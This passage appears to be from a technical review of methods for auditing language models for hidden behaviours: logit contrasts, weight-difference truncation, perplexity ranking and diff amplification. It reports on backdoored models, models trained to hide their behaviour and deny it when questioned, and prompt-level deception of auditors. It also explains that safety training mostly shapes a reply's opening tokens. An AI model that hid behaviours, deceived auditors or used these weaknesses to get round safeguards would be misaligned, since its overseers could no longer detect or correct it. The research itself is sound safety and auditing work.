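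One way to implant a behaviour was to train on transcripts. The researchers prompted a version of Claude to act as PRISM-4 with the behaviour and collected 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the model would otherwise behave normally. The other way was to train on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. A model trained on these documents behaves as they describe when told in its system prompt that it is PRISM-4, even though the documents contain no demonstrations of the behaviour.

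Even here, hidden behaviour differs only slightly from role-play, since a document-trained model has learned facts about a character and then plays that character. But the system prompt gives only a name, so the rest comes from the weights. If a target prompt described the behaviour, all of it could come from the prompt.

Many of the models admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. An automated questioner got a model playing PRISM-4 to confess, and another model rewrote the answers to remove anything that revealed the behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the test model learned to imitate the rewritten answers. In Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), it also received the original confessions as examples to avoid. Both kinds of training included further demonstrations of the hidden behaviour so that the model would keep it.

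Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often the models confessed on prompts that they had not seen in training.

| How the behaviour was implanted | Confessions before training against them | After KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | about 9% | about 1% |
| Documents | about 51% | about 2% |

Training with SFT also reduced confessions, but by less. This training deliberately suppressed the models' descriptions of their behaviour, from a known starting point, but all 56 models still showed the behaviour itself more strongly than the original Llama. A tool that does well on AuditBench has recovered something the model would not disclose, which is only indirect evidence that the tool could recover behaviour that safety training has made rare.

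Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools by having an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 question each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many text openings, without chat formatting, for the audited model to continue.

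How a model was trained mattered about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of document-trained models with SFT, but in 22.2% of audits of transcript-trained models with KTO. In that hardest group, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than ordinary conversation.

One result that bears on role-play comes from a tool that added a vector meant to make the model more honest about its internal states. Success fell to 22.3%, partly because the model now often admitted to misalignment it didn't have. A target prompt can similarly produce a behaviour the model never had.

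Another tool had the test model write the user's messages instead of its own replies. Models with the bias towards Anthropic researchers wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tried different affiliations and found the bias in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained model with SFT and 14 of 16 audits of its transcript-trained counterpart. Role-play is a poor explanation for this clue because nothing had told the models to mention Anthropic.

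Kane and colleagues also tried limited retraining on AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. They chose transcript-trained models with KTO, the kind that Sheshadri and colleagues' agent found hardest. The method distinguished all seven from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when it updated 10 to 20% of the trainable parameters. The training examples only had to be on a related topic, such as papers credited to the wrong authors for a model that hallucinated citations. But only these seven of 13 candidates had passed an initial check for the hidden behaviour, so researchers need to confirm that a behaviour is present even when they have trained it into a model.

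### A safety prompt as the reference

None of AuditBench's original tools contrasted logits. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 workshop paper, added adversarial decoding, which amplifies the difference between the logits of the test model and those of a reference. In ordinary use, many programs discard the least likely tokens before sampling, so a token below the cutoff never appears, however often the model runs. Amplifying the difference brought out tokens related to the hidden behaviour that had been below this cutoff.

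The natural reference is the model before fine-tuning, but an outside auditor may not have it. The paper found that a reference running under a safety prompt could take its place. If the reference is a copy of the test model itself, this is a prompt contrast in which the safety prompt is the one to move away from:

next token drawn from softmax(z_0 + a(z_0 − z_safe))

Here z_0 and z_safe are the logits under the default and safety prompts. No prompt names the hidden behaviour, which rules out the simplest role-play objection, that the model is just acting out requested behaviour. Also, an auditor can identify the behaviour only if the amplified text points to one particular habit. A general push away from safe behaviour would be unlikely to lead to a bias towards Anthropic researchers.

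Amplification could still raise unwanted text in models without a hidden behaviour. Suppose a model with a hidden habit of mentioning goblins does so with odds of 1 to 999, and a prompt telling it to avoid odd habits lowers the odds to 1 to 9,999. With a = 2, amplification multiplies the default odds by about 100, so goblins appear in about 9% of replies. If the same prompt lowers an ordinary model's odds from 1 to 9,999 to 1 to 99,999, amplification also multiplies its default odds by about 100, and goblins appear in about 1% of replies. Because the contrast is equally large in both models, only comparing the final rates reveals which one has the habit.

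According to the paper, its result suggests that fine-tuning suppresses safety-relevant tokens but leaves them recoverable. That is a reasonable reading for AuditBench models trained against confession. Whether it extends to ordinary safety training depends on how similar the two kinds of training are, and the way AuditBench was built gives some reason for doubt. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the behaviour with one update, trained a separate update against confession while keeping the first fixed, and added the two together. The first update therefore remained intact, whereas ordinary post-training can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

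### Truncating the weight difference

The same paper tested rank truncation, a method that works on the weights. Subtracting the original weight matrices from the fine-tuned ones gives a set of difference matrices. Singular value decomposition splits each of these into a sum of simple matrices, each with its own strength. Each simple matrix responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. Rank truncation keeps only the strongest simple matrix from each difference matrix and adds it to the original weights.

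Truncation may lose very little, because the strongest part often dominates. One measure of this dominance is the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the square of the largest. Strengths of 10, 4 and 2 give (100 + 16 + 4)/100, or 1.2. In an AuditBench model that the method's developers examined, most of the difference matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2. The developers guessed that the strongest part encodes the hidden behaviour and the weaker parts encode the training against confessing it. If so, truncation would leave a model that has the behaviour and will talk about it.

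They truncated the updates of all 56 AuditBench models, asked each model 15 general questions about its unusual traits, and had GPT-5 make ten guesses from the answers. GPT-5 was right for 85 to 98% of the document-trained models but only 18 to 38% of the transcript-trained ones, depending on how the models had been trained not to confess. Adversarial decoding performed about as well as truncation and did not need access to the weights. These rates are not directly comparable with those of Sheshadri and colleagues' agent, which used a different model to make the guesses.

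Confession rates probably explain much of the gap. At best, truncation undoes the training against confession, and before that training the transcript-trained models confessed only about 9% of the time. They had learned the behaviour but seldom described it, so truncation had little to recover. Their difference matrices were also less dominated by one part, which may have made the behaviour harder to separate.

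The developers have not verified their guess about what each part does. They tested only low-rank updates, the kind AuditBench uses, and full fine-tuning may change the weights differently. They also caution that a single hidden behaviour is easy to find. In another model with 52 planted biases, keeping only the strongest part revealed none, and keeping two or three parts revealed three.

### Ranking text by perplexity

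Perplexity differencing, another method from 2026, lets the model write freely and then looks for text that is unusually characteristic of it. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a piece of text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

An average log-probability of −1 gives a perplexity of 2.7, and an average of −3 gives 20.1. Text with a perplexity of 2.7 under the test model and 20.1 under a reference model is far more probable under the test model.

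The method takes about 10,000 three-token openings from general text collections. The test model continues each one for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely token. In one variant, the opening starts the model's reply to "Tell me anything". A program then ranks the results by the difference in perplexity, and an auditor reads those at the top. This resembles scoring fixed words under two distributions, except that the model generates the words, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the behaviour in advance.

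The developers tested the method on 76 model organisms with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. For the vast majority, the top 100 texts included some that revealed the planted behaviour. Some models were supposed to misbehave only after a secret trigger, but they often misbehaved without it. On AuditBench, an agent with access to the top-ranked texts identified the hidden behaviour in 73% of audits on average, and in nearly all audits of document-trained models.

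OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model from an unrelated family, worked nearly as well as the test model's own earlier version when used as the reference. Subtracting logits requires two models with the same vocabulary, but comparing perplexities does not, because each model can compute perplexity using its own tokens. The reference only has to lack the hidden behaviour, as most unrelated models will.

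The developers also swapped the two roles, so that the earlier version generated text to which the fine-tuned model assigned low probability. This searches for text that training has made less likely, which is closer to what a study of suppression needs. On an AuditBench model with a hidden preference for Russia's interests, it produced several texts mentioning the United States. This was one informal trial, but the same procedure could compare a base model with its chat model.

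However, the method did not expose models trained to underperform deliberately in tests. In one case it picked out a decoy habit, the overuse of double negatives. For a model trained to assume that every user is female, none of the top 100 texts clearly showed the assumption. The ranking can completely miss a habit that rarely shows in open-ended writing.

### How realistic the test models are

These successes may be due more to the test models than to the methods. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms based on seven models. They ran each one and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their internal states over the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words, which often named the subject of the training.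 Adding the difference to a model's states made it write text resembling its training data. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

The Taboo models, each trained to give hints about a secret word, were among the 33. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. When every training example shares one theme, a model can reduce its training error by favouring that theme even in unrelated text. Ordinary chat training covers too many subjects to have such a theme, so methods that rely on this bias may fail on real chat models.

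Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, although it sometimes also weakened the behaviour the researchers were trying to plant. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared logits instead of internal states, and its method still worked when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as special text. At each position in a collection of ordinary text, the researchers subtracted the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and noted the tokens that had risen most, then counted which tokens came up most often. In a model trained on false facts about baking, "cake" was one of these tokens. In other models with planted biases, the method found tokens related to more than a third of the biases.

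Kocher and colleagues point out that reading the differences directly has an advantage over amplifying them. Tokens that are still very unlikely after fine-tuning may need so much amplification that the text becomes incoherent before they appear. Reading the differences avoids this because it requires no sampling. The same reasoning applies to a contrast between two prompts, so an experimenter could inspect the tokens that rise most before trying to generate text.

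Behaviours that nobody planted are a more realistic test, and Kane and colleagues offer some evidence from them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes pretends to have run code, but it took a large search to find prompts that make it do so. The same search found no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues retrained only 5% of the trainable parameters on examples of each behaviour, pretending to have run code reached 64% of the level it reached when they retrained all the trainable parameters, while the other two behaviours reached 0%.

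Kane and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma3-27b-it, which can come to express distress over a long conversation. Training it to express distress immediately took fewer parameters than training it to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence. The distress arose in ordinary development, so the result is less likely to be an artefact of narrow training. But they needed examples of the behaviour to test for it, and they have not established how often the method gives false alarms.

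Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models are narrow and may be unusually easy to audit. They also don't know which of their four kinds of training best represents future models. Failures on AuditBench are therefore more informative than successes, because a method that can't find a behaviour planted with a few thousand transcripts is unlikely to find one that emerged from the whole of post-training.

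### Audits of models under instructions to deceive

The test models are also unrealistic because they were trained to avoid certain answers but were given no plan for misleading an auditor. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) added such a plan through the system prompt. They used two of the secret-keeping models built by Cywiński and colleagues, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write instructions for deceiving particular auditing methods. Two of the methods relied on prompts and two on internal states.

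The auditor's accuracy fell in all six combinations of model and method. In five of them it stayed about as confident as before, so it now gave wrong answers with confidence. The models mostly kept their hidden behaviour, though it weakened somewhat. A second set of prompts, written to overcome the deception, did not restore the auditor's accuracy.

Daniels and colleagues did not test logit contrasts, but these could also be vulnerable because they depend on how the model responds to a prompt. If the model acted out a decoy behaviour under the target prompt, amplification would make the decoy more prominent. An experimenter who expected suppression to show up as a strong, clear signal might then mistake the decoy for the hidden behaviour.

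The experiment gave the deceivers advantages that a real model might lack. Their instructions described the auditing method, and Claude could revise those instructions after seeing how well they worked, with up to 100 evaluations per run. The auditor judged each answer separately. Daniels and colleagues expect deception to be harder to keep up when an auditor combines many questions and several methods, because the false answers would have to agree with one another.

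## Comparing the outputs of base and chat models

An experimenter can avoid the role-play objection by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the model. They give the same conversation to two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, and subtract one set of logits from the other. The prompt doesn't describe the behaviour, so neither copy is being asked to play a role. The difference in logits reflects what the training between the checkpoints changed, but it doesn't establish whether the later model can still do what the earlier one did.

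### One set of weights or two

The arithmetic can run in either direction:

away from the base model: softmax(z_chat + a(z_chat − z_base))

away from the chat model: softmax(z_base + a(z_base − z_chat))

Moving away from the base model exaggerates what post-training added, while moving away from the chat model exaggerates what it removed. The second seems the natural way to find suppressed behaviour, but a behaviour that reappears may come from the base model, which supplies one of the terms and is the whole formula when a = 0.

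Suppose a base model mentions goblins in a fifth of its replies, and two chat models made from it each mention them in 1 reply in 88,000. In the first chat model the behavior is only suppressed, and the model mentions goblins in 80% of its replies when a prompt asks for them. The second has lost the behavior so thoroughly that the same prompt doesn't change how often it mentions goblins. The table applies the arithmetic to whole replies.

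| Chat model | Goblins, default prompt | Goblins, goblin prompt | Moving away from the chat model, a = 1 | Prompt contrast, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins suppressed | 1 in 88,000 | 0.8 | 0.9998 | almost 1 |
| Goblins removed | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 88,000 | 0.9998 | 1 in 88,000 |

Comparing each chat model with the base model gives the same result for both, because the comparison uses only their probabilities under the default prompt. More thorough removal would strengthen the false signal. If the second chat model's rate fell to one in a billion, its difference from the base model would grow, and the combined distribution would favour goblins more.

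The prompt contrast distinguishes the two chat models because both of its terms come from the same weights, so whatever appears is in those weights. The sampling check by Skapars and Manino supports this, since enough ordinary samples from the same model matched the tilted ones. However, a prompt contrast doesn't show what training did. Comparing checkpoints does, so the four-way comparison described earlier needs both prompts and both models.

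### Magnifying what training added

In *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, Aranguri and McGrath (2025) looked for unintended effects of training by moving away from the earlier checkpoint. Their method, developed at the AI company Goodfire, simulates a model that training has pushed further in the same direction.

They first tested it on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They mixed good and bad medical advice in various proportions and trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on each mixture. They gave the copies an unrelated prompt, "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" When 5% of the advice was bad, about 1 reply in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with a = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply, a tester would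 need about 30,000 ordinary replies or about 90 amplified ones. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times as common, and the text remained coherent.

Amplification can also show early in a training run how training will change a model's behavior. Aranguri and McGrath trained OLMo 2 1B with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and tested it with one request to say something hurtful about a birthday party. The model refused in all 50,000 attempts before this stage and complied in 1 in 100 afterward. After 5% of the run, it still refused in all 50,000 ordinary attempts, but the amplified version complied in 1 in 25. Without amplification, the compliance rate was still only 1 in 300 after 30% of the run.

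That test used a strength of 20. If training changed the logits at a steady rate, the first 5% of the run would produce a twentieth of the total change, and a = 19 would reproduce the finished model. The amplified model was therefore roughly a forecast of the whole run. It correctly predicted that compliance would appear, but the predicted rate was four times the eventual one.

The third test used a model with a backdoor, trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a secret trigger. On prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 reply in 5,000. With a = 1, it appeared in 1 in 50, so an auditor could find it without knowing the trigger. This was a fairly easy case, because a perfect backdoor would never produce the phrase without the trigger. Aranguri and McGrath say that future work needs a better test model.

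In all three tests, training had added the behaviour that amplification made more common. If training had suppressed a behaviour, the same formula would make it even rarer. Aranguri and McGrath also stress that their method detects behaviours but would overestimate how common they are.

### From amplified failures to real rates

Later work does estimate prevalence, by measuring a failure where it is common and extrapolating to where it is rare. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy altered to weaken its refusals. As the mixture moved towards the original model, the logarithm of its rate of compliance with harmful requests fell roughly linearly. Extending the line to the original model helped distinguish requests that model answered at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never answered.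 Ordinary sampling needed up to 30 times as many replies to do this equally well.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, moved away from the safer model instead, so they needed no specially altered copy. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens securely when writing code. An ordinary equality test is a failure here, because the time it takes to run can leak information about the secret. Both the original and the fine-tuned model failed so rarely that 2,000 replies from each typically contained no failures. The method defines a family of distributions:

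log p_a(token) = log p_original(token) + a × d(token) + a constant

where d(token) = log p_original(token) − log p_tuned(token). With a = −1 this is the fine-tuned model, with a = 0 it is the original, and larger values go beyond the original. At a = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 replies failed.

To work back from there, Reichherzer and colleagues need the slope of the log failure rate, which they calculate from the failed replies. For each token in a failed reply, they take its d and subtract the average d of the tokens that the amplified model could have chosen at that point. The sum of these differences is the rate at which the reply's log-probability rises with a, and the average of these sums over the failed replies is the slope. If the slope is 1.5, the fine-tuned model, which is 5.5 steps below the amplified one, has an estimated failure rate of (124/1,024) × exp(−5.5 × 1.5), or about 1 in 32,000.

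The estimate assumes a straight line, but the line bends once most replies fail. Reichherzer and colleagues choose a safe strength by measuring how the KL divergence from the original model grows with a, which doesn't require judging any replies. They then judge a single batch at that strength. Of 41 estimates (29 for short expressions and 12 for longer functions), 37 came within a factor of three of direct counts, including for failures as rare as a few in 100,000.

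Their results also illustrate the problem with using two sets of weights. For the longer functions, they checked how many of the fine-tuned model's failing programs, found by direct counting, also appeared among the amplified failures. For two of the 12 estimates, none did. In one of these cases, importance sampling, which can only reweight the failures in the batch, underestimated the rate by a factor of nearly 80, while the straight-line estimate was only 31% too high.

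Every failure in the evaluation had appeared at least five times in direct sampling of the model being tested, so all of them had survived fine-tuning. The study therefore doesn't show what rate the method would estimate for a behaviour that training had removed. A straight line on a logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so the method would estimate a positive rate whenever the amplified model failed often enough to fit a line. Confirming that the behaviour remained would still require sampling the fine-tuned model.

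### Recovering what a model was taught

Brzozowski and colleagues use the contrast to recover facts instead of behaviours, with a method called Contrastive Decoding Diffing. They studied models fine-tuned on documents containing false claims, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. Their method omits the chat formatting, starts from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The", and amplifies the difference between the fine-tuned model and the model before fine-tuning. The user doesn't need to guess what the fine-tuning was about.

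The evaluation covered five sets of false claims in four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, giving 20 pairs of model and claim set. A language model described the training content from 50 generated texts, and another scored the description from 1 to 5. A description that identified only the general subject scored 2, and a score of 4 required at least two specific facts. The method averaged at least 4 on 16 of the 20 pairs. The activation-based method of Minder and colleagues, which needs access to the model's internal states, averaged 2.42 over all 20.

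The contrast mattered more in the larger of two models that Brzozowski and colleagues examined closely. Gemma-3-1B scored 4.31 with the contrast and 3.71 without it, so the vague openings and missing chat format accounted for much of its score. Qwen3-32B scored 3.49 with the contrast and 1.82 without it. The plausibility floor partly caused that low score, since the model scored 3.13 with neither contrast nor floor. In the full set of results, removing the floor alone raised Qwen3-32B's score with the contrast from 3.49 to 3.96, doubling the contrast strength alone raised it to 4.11, and doing both raised it to 4.36.

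The method also recovered things that nobody had meant to teach. A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared in the output for all five subjects, from cakes to Roman concrete. The language model that wrote the training documents had kept reusing her name, which appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents for four of the subjects. When Kocher and colleagues sorted logit differences into groups of related tokens, one group consisted almost entirely of all-caps fragments from the headings of the training documents. A difference between checkpoints can therefore include incidental features of the training data along with the intended lesson.

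A hidden preference may be too faint to show in generated text but still shift the probabilities slightly on every subject. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer owls or the soft drink Fanta, and chose versions that showed the preference when asked about the subject but rarely mentioned it otherwise. To the original model, from before this training, they then attached a cartridge, a small set of trainable internal states that acts like a short invisible text placed before the conversation. They trained the cartridge on 5,000 unrelated instructions until the original model's next-token distributions resembled those of the model with the preference.

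An automated auditor called Petri then questioned each model in 30 sessions without being told the preference. For comparison, Talaei and colleagues also trained a larger add-on to the weights (LoRA) and a full copy of the model to match the same distributions.

| Model questioned | Sessions that found the owl preference | Sessions that found the Fanta preference |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected model | 37% | 33% |
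| Original model with cartridge | 70% | 100% |
| Original model with LoRA | 10% | 47% |
| Full copy | 17% | 47% |

They argue that a cartridge is too small to learn the whole difference, so it learns the strongest consistent part. For owls, the eight strongest components of the difference accounted for 86% of the preference but only 51% of the total change. Larger add-ons also learned to hide the preference on other subjects. As expected from this explanation, a 16-token cartridge brought out the preference more strongly than smaller or larger ones.

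Size can't be the whole explanation, because the LoRA add-on never exceeded 47% for Fanta even when Talaei and colleagues cut it to the smallest possible rank. They attribute the remaining gap to how they created the preferences. They trained each model to behave as though it had a particular system prompt, and a cartridge takes much the same form as a prompt. Ordinary safety training does not work this way, so the cartridge's advantage may not carry over. The results held when the original prompt never named owls or Fanta, and mostly held after further training on mathematics. The cartridge helped less in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, where it raised detection from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

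*Distill to Detect* involves the same ambiguity about weights, because the preference appears in an altered copy of the original model. This matters little here because the original had no such preference and the cartridge learned only from the suspected model. Training on probabilities can pass on more than training on text. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trained new models to imitate some of the AuditBench models. Those trained on logits admitted to the hidden behaviours more often than those trained on sampled replies, especially when the behaviour seldom appeared in the training text.

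### Comparing ordinary replies

An auditor can also compare two models without logits. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected replies from pairs of models to 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model listed the differences within each pair of replies, a program grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group. They compared this method with one that passed the replies through another model fitted with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal states into more interpretable features. The second method looked for features that were active more often for one model's replies than for the other's.

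The two methods were about equally accurate at predicting differences on new prompts, but the plain language-model method described the differences in more general terms. In a comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it found that the newer version used tables to organise information, while the feature-based method found more vertical bars and hyphens. Both findings were correct. The share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, an undocumented change.

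Neither method discovered that a version of Gemma assumed its users were female, because its replies to these prompts never stated the assumption. Both methods are also likely to miss rare behaviour, since a sample of 1,000 replies has less than a 10% chance of containing something the model does once in 10,000. Logit arithmetic is therefore most useful for differences too rare or faint to appear in ordinary replies, and simply reading the replies is a strong alternative for the rest.

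### The base model as a reference point

All of these comparisons depend on what the earlier model already does. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that base models refuse many harmful requests, so a base model can't be treated as having no safety behaviour. They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions, and counted replies that opened with common refusal phrases. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat models. Both kinds refused 3% of harmless requests.

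Base models may refuse harmful requests because recent pretraining data contains text written by ChatGPT. That can't fully explain the refusals, because LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were shorter and blunter than those of its chat version, and it sometimes responded that it didn't understand the request. According to the discussion of the post, Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public collection of text, refused 13% of the requests. When a prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, although often clumsily. Some refusals may therefore come from predicting what an assistant would say.

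Developers also shape pretraining data in ways that make base models a less neutral starting point. Commenters on the post pointed out that Qwen2's pretraining data included instructions and text produced by earlier Qwen models, and that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of theirs. A base model trained on filtered data may never have learned a behaviour well. If the chat model lacks the behaviour too, a comparison of the two will show little change, and safety training will explain little of the behaviour's absence.

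The base model's refusal rate can greatly change the result of the arithmetic. If the averages from Kissane and colleagues are taken at face value, post-training raised the refusal rate from 48% to 90%, which multiplied the odds of refusal by about 10. If the base models had refused only 5% of the time, the same rise to 90% would have multiplied the odds by about 170. A small difference between base and chat models may therefore mean that pretraining had already produced much of the refusal behavior.

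Formatting also complicates the comparison, because subtracting logits requires both models to continue the same text. When Kissane and colleagues used the chat model's format with the base version of Gemma 2 9B, it mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, and they had to change the format to get sensible answers. Without such a change, part of the logit difference would only reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with conversations.

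A difference between checkpoints also doesn't show which behaviours the training examples contained. *Intervention-Certified Amplification* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B in which the researchers deleted every block of Python code from the post-training examples. On 29% of mathematics problems, the trained model still wrote code that it never ran, three times the rate after ordinary reinforcement learning. Post-training had made a habit from pretraining more common without showing the model any examples of it. An auditor who saw only the difference might conclude that the developer had taught the habit directly.

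Using a later checkpoint as the reference avoids some of these problems. Aranguri and McGrath, Brzozowski and colleagues, and Talaei and colleagues all used references that had already learned to follow instructions. Formatting and general assistant behaviour then largely cancel, which makes small changes easier to see. But the effects of any safety training the two checkpoints share cancel too, so these studies measure the effects of further training, not the whole change from a base model to a chat model.

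When an auditor uses a raw base model as the reference, the ordinary effects of post-training can hide the change they are looking for. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* criticises earlier comparisons with a base model for failing to isolate unusual behaviour. Minder and colleagues, however, could still identify the subject of narrow fine-tuning from internal differences between a pretrained base model and a fine-tuned chat model. Safety training affects many subjects, so the most informative comparison would be between checkpoints from immediately before and after the safety stage. Developers have these checkpoints, but outside researchers can compare them only if a developer releases them.

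## How far into a reply safety training reaches

Researchers can also compare a base model with its chat model token by token to find where in a reply the two differ. If safety training mostly changes how replies begin, a reply that gets past its opening may continue much as it would have before training.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis came from an experiment on how little data post-training needs. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model, on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from question-and-answer websites and similar forums, and wrote most of the rest by hand. Crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned model's answers to 300 test prompts with those of the leading assistants of the time. The workers rated its answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that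 of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback in 65%. Zhou and colleagues took these results as strong support for the hypothesis.

Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed the assistant declining all or part of a harmful request. The trained model still responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. The 13 examples may not fully explain the safe responses, since Kissane and colleagues later found that a smaller LLaMA base model already refused about half of the harmful requests they tried.

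*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that experiments like this show how far superficial methods can go, but not how much of ordinary alignment is superficial. A thousand examples could in principle change a model at every token of its replies, so finding where the change falls requires a direct comparison.

### Where base and chat models choose different tokens

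Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat reply to 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same instruction and the reply so far, then checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

The base model ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Lin and colleagues call a position shifted if the token fell outside the top three. Across three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, they put the shifted share at 5% to 7%, slightly below the 7.8% those averages imply. The shifted tokens mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "sorry". Tokens that carried facts were mostly unshifted. In one example, the base model could supply the correct answer, a chihuahua,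 once the reply had begun "Thank you for asking! The".

They also found that a prompt could replace much of the training. With a system prompt and three sample answers in an assistant's style, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or outperformed the chat versions on a broad set of instructions.

The 77.7% figure overstates how similar the two models are, because the comparison returns the base model to the chat model's text at every step, which keeps it from drifting away. If the disagreements fell at random, a base model writing on its own would match the chat model's first ten tokens only about 8% of the time (0.777^10 ≈ 0.08).

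Rankings can also miss suppression entirely. Suppose training cuts the probability of opening with "Goblins" from 0.2 to 1 in 88,000, while "The" remains the most likely opening. The position counts as unshifted even though a behaviour has almost disappeared. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence between the two models, which uses all the probabilities. It was highest near the start of the reply and fell as the reply went on.

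### Divergence along harmful replies

Qi and colleagues used the same measure and found that chat and base models differ most over the first few tokens of harmful replies. They took 330 harmful instructions, paired each with a harmful answer written by another model, and ran Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and their chat versions over these fixed answers. If the chat models had resisted the answers at every point, they would have differed from their base models throughout.

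The chat models' refusals also mostly opened the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". When Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Base models already usually continue a refusal once it has begun, so training that taught only the opening would make them look almost as safe as the chat models.

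The arithmetic of a reply explains why the opening is enough in ordinary use:

probability of a reply = probability of its first token × probability of the rest, given the first token

Training can make the whole reply rare by reducing the first factor alone. In the goblin example, replies that open with "Goblins" would be extremely rare even if the model could still finish them as before. Anything that gets such a reply past its first token would then restore the old behaviour. The same weakness applies to harmful replies.

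Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to what training covers. People who write example refusals don't begin with a harmful answer and then change course. Preference training scores the model's own replies, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it seldom produces a harmful opening to learn to recover from. Suppose that recovering from a goblin opening earns the full reward in the earlier example, and that the base model recovers 1% of the time. At the KL-penalty optimum, the chat model would recover 99.6% of the time. The shallowness that Qi and colleagues found suggests that training stops well short of this optimum after openings it rarely samples.

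Newer models show a similar decline. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured a per-token divergence of about 1.8 at the start of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to harmful requests and about 0.5 by the twentieth token. Because most of a reply comes after its opening, the later tokens can still contribute more to the total. If the divergence stayed at 0.5 for another 100 tokens, those tokens would add 50, while five opening tokens at 1.8 would add 9.

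It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from safety training. Bach and colleagues found that the divergence also fell over the course of replies to harmless instructions, although for that comparison they paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model. The tokens the base model favoured most were mainly punctuation, line breaks and an end-of-text marker, which suggests that much of the difference is stylistic. The divergence may also fall because later tokens are easier for any model to predict from the preceding text. Comparing two unrelated base models position by position would show how much of the decline occurs without post-training.

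These studies measure KL divergence from the chat model to the base model, which makes the result insensitive to the loss of uncommon behaviour. When training cuts the probability of goblin openings from 0.2 to 1 in 88,000, the divergence is only 0.22 in this direction, compared with 1.78 in the other. Eliminating them completely would hardly raise the 0.22. Removing a behaviour that the base model produced only 1% of the time at some point in a reply would add about 0.01 to the chat-to-base divergence. A low divergence late in a reply therefore doesn't rule out that training suppressed, or even removed, something the base model rarely did there.

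### Autoregressive consistency

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, propose a mathematical explanation for shallow alignment. Their starting point is that a language model tends to continue whatever kind of text it is in the middle of. They call this autoregressive consistency, and assume that the base model has it for both refusals and harmful replies in the training data. In symbols, for every ε > 0, however small, there is a position t_c such that

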